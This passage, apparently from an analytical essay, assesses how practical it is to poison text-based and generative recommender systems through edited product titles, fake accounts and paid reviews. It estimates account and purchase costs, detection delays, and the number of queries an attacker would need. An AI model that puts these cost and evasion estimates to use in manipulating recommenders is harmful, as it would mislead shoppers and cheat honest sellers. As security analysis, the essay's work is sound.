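On LinkedIn, fake interactions could also work as a text attack, because the text that describes a post includes its like and view counts. Fake likes could change the post's vector within about 30 minutes, without retraining. The effect may be small, since in a test on a smaller dataset the correlation between a post's popularity and its score was only 0.12, even after the engineers changed the prompt to give popularity more weight.

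Many sellers already write their listings to attract searches. The sample title in Taobao's report, for example, is "Insulated Lock Rod Insulated Construction Scaffolding Electrified Insulation High Voltage Electric Power Frame". Text that researchers would treat as clean probably contains many such attempts.

Marketplaces restrict this practice, known as keyword stuffing. Amazon's *New product title requirements effective January 21, 2025* limited most titles to 200 characters, banned symbols such as "!" and "?" outside brand names, and prohibited using most words more than twice. Amazon's *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026) cut the limit to 75 characters for all products except media and added a separate 125-character field for further details. Amazon's AI gradually rewrites titles that are still too long. The Taobao title is 110 characters long in English,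 so it would have met the 2025 rules but not the 2026 limit.

These rules stop long strings of keywords and some inserted punctuation, but not the word swaps that worked on RecFormer. The altered toy title "Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park" has 43 characters and repeats no word. The title rules also don't cover product descriptions, which TextSimu rewrote.

### The price of fake accounts

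Fake interactions cost more than an edited title, although the accounts are cheap. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell this verification in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, including $0.12 for an Amazon account and $0.11 for TikTok or LinkedIn.

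The table applies the Amazon price to a shop with ten million users. The last column shows the cost if each account also buys the target product for $33, the average price in a study of Amazon products with fake reviews.

| Share of real users | Example of an experiment | Accounts needed | Verification | One purchase each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | IndirectAD | 5,000 | $600 | $165,000 |
| 0.1% | VENOMREC | 10,000 | $1,200 | $330,000 |
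| 0.5% | AlignPoison (if each user supplies one history) | 50,000 | $6,000 | $1.65 million |
| 1% | LoRec | 100,000 | $12,000 | $3.3 million |
| 2% | Zhao and colleagues | 200,000 | $24,000 | $6.6 million |
| 5% | AgentSA | 500,000 | $60,000 | $16.5 million |

Verifying enough accounts to reach 0.1% would cost only about $1,200, though Wang and colleagues called even that share impractically high. The actual cost would be higher because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The price also varies by country, averaging $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan.

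On a shopping site, the purchases are the larger obstacle. Sellers who buy their own product get much of the money back, so the last column overstates their loss. But the fake profiles in the experiments also contained filler items, and the money spent on those goes to other sellers. Six fillers at $45, the average price of competing products in the same study, would cost $270 per account, or $2.7 million for 10,000 accounts. Attackers could choose cheaper fillers, or view them without buying if the recommender also learns from views.

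Attackers can interact with videos on a video platform without buying products. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. Some of these views might never influence a recommender, because some systems filter out short plays. OneRec drops the half of sessions with the shortest play time in one training stage, and GenRec leaves very short plays out of users' histories. These filters target uninformative data rather than fraud, and a bot may get past them by playing videos to the end.

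### Paid reviewers on Amazon

The $33 figure comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), which examines how sellers in a real shop recruit reviewers through private Facebook groups. The study found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and receives a refund from the seller. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

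This method avoids the costs of fake accounts and fillers in the table, because the reviewers are real customers with their own purchase histories. But the seller has little control over what a reviewer buys just before the target, and the attack in *AlignPoison* depended on the order of purchases.

The campaigns were also far smaller than the attacks in the experiments. Average weekly sales, including the reviewers' own purchases, rose from about 16 to 20 units when recruitment began. Over an average campaign of 23 days, that is about 13 extra sales. The number of paid purchases may have been higher, because sales had been falling beforehand, but it was probably far below the 5,000 accounts in the table's first row.

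Even 13 purchases could affect an ID-based recommender. The median product in the study had 45 reviews when recruitment began. In the linear model with λ = 1, if the recommender learns only from reviews, 13 fake ones move an ID-based item's prediction 22% of the way to the attacker's value. They move the prediction for a text-based item with a leverage of 0.001 about 1% of the way. A typical product might have had about 350 purchases, and if the recommender learns from all of them, the ID-based figure falls to about 4%. At this scale, text mainly protects products with few recorded reviews or purchases.

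He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's enforcement to show that manipulated ratings raise sales substantially. Products with manipulated ratings also rose in Amazon's search results and largely kept their positions for two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. High ratings also persuade customers directly, so these findings don't show that anyone poisoned a recommendation model.

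### Detection and reversal

Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, using signals such as links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history. For 2025, it says only that it blocked hundreds of millions. These totals indicate how common attempts are, but not how many fake reviews get through. Legal action also helped shut down more than 100 websites tied to fake reviews and scams in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Recasts Marketplace Fraud as a Broader Trust Problem*. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews since October 2024.

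Some fake reviews that get through stay up for weeks. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that recruited reviewers, compared with 23% on competing products, but the median delay before deletion was 53 days. Snapchat's recommender trains on new data every hour, so a 53-day delay there would span more than 1,200 updates.

Deleting a review doesn't by itself remove the purchase from a recommender's training data. The platform would also have to discard the purchase and retrain the model, or wait until newer data outweigh it. An edited title is easier to reverse if the model hasn't trained on it, because the platform only has to restore the old text and encode it again.

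A text edit is also less risky for the seller, who can restore the old title before anyone investigates, whereas purchases leave a record. If a title breaks Amazon's length rule, the listing stays active while Amazon corrects it. Fake reviews can lead to legal action, although He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio did not observe Amazon removing products or banning sellers for them.

### Queries, data and retraining

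For each query, Zhang and colleagues apparently measured a title's exposure on a tenth of users, which would be a million people on a platform with ten million users. An outside seller could use a sample of fake accounts instead. Measuring an exposure of p with a standard error of s takes about p(1 − p)/s² accounts. For an exposure of 0.4% and a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, that is about 4,000 accounts, or $480 at the Amazon price. The seller could reuse them for every title, but the accounts' histories would have to resemble those of real customers. A text attack fitted to a live recommender may therefore need fake accounts too.

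If the platform took half an hour to reflect each change, 116 trials would also take about two and a half days. Snapchat computes its recommendations once a day, so the same number of trials there would take almost four months, and changes in the catalogue and in users' tastes would add noise to the results.

An attacker can't realistically see 20% of the interactions on a video platform. OneRec trains on about 18 billion examples a day, and outsiders can't see how long each person watched a video. Reviews on a shopping site are public, so an attacker could collect many of them, but the site's recommender may also learn from clicks and unreviewed purchases, which the attacker can't see.

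Researchers usually poison a fixed dataset, train once and measure the result. But Kuaishou's live-streaming recommender, described in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), learns continuously from a 30-second window of data. Fake interactions could influence such a model quickly, but genuine data might soon outweigh them, so the attacker might have to keep adding more. The service has about 400 million daily users, so an attacker would need about four million accounts to equal 1% of them.

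Platforms also filter their data in ways that most experiments omit. To build its item codes, Taobao pairs products that often occur together in customers' histories, then discards pairs whose text and images are dissimilar. This would remove many links created by random fake profiles, but not those created by a segment attack. The recommender also learns from click histories in a separate step.

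### What a lack of public incidents would show

The companies' accounts of these systems focus on engagement, sales and computing costs, so we can't tell from them whether anyone has poisoned one. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence of safety, because platforms have little reason to publicise poisoning. They also may not notice it, since a product that gains a few thousand extra viewers through fake data looks much like one that has become popular.

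Tests on live users would not reveal the problem either. Taobao's test of RecGPT-V3 found a 1.28% rise in total views of product pages, but the effect of promoting one product would be too small to notice in that total. The old and new systems may also have learned from the same fake interactions.

A lack of complaints would be stronger evidence against crude attacks than against small text edits. If someone pushed an irrelevant product into millions of people's recommendations, customers and competing sellers would probably complain. Small text edits are less likely to attract attention, because a seller who gains exposure by changing three words of a title may not have broken any rule.
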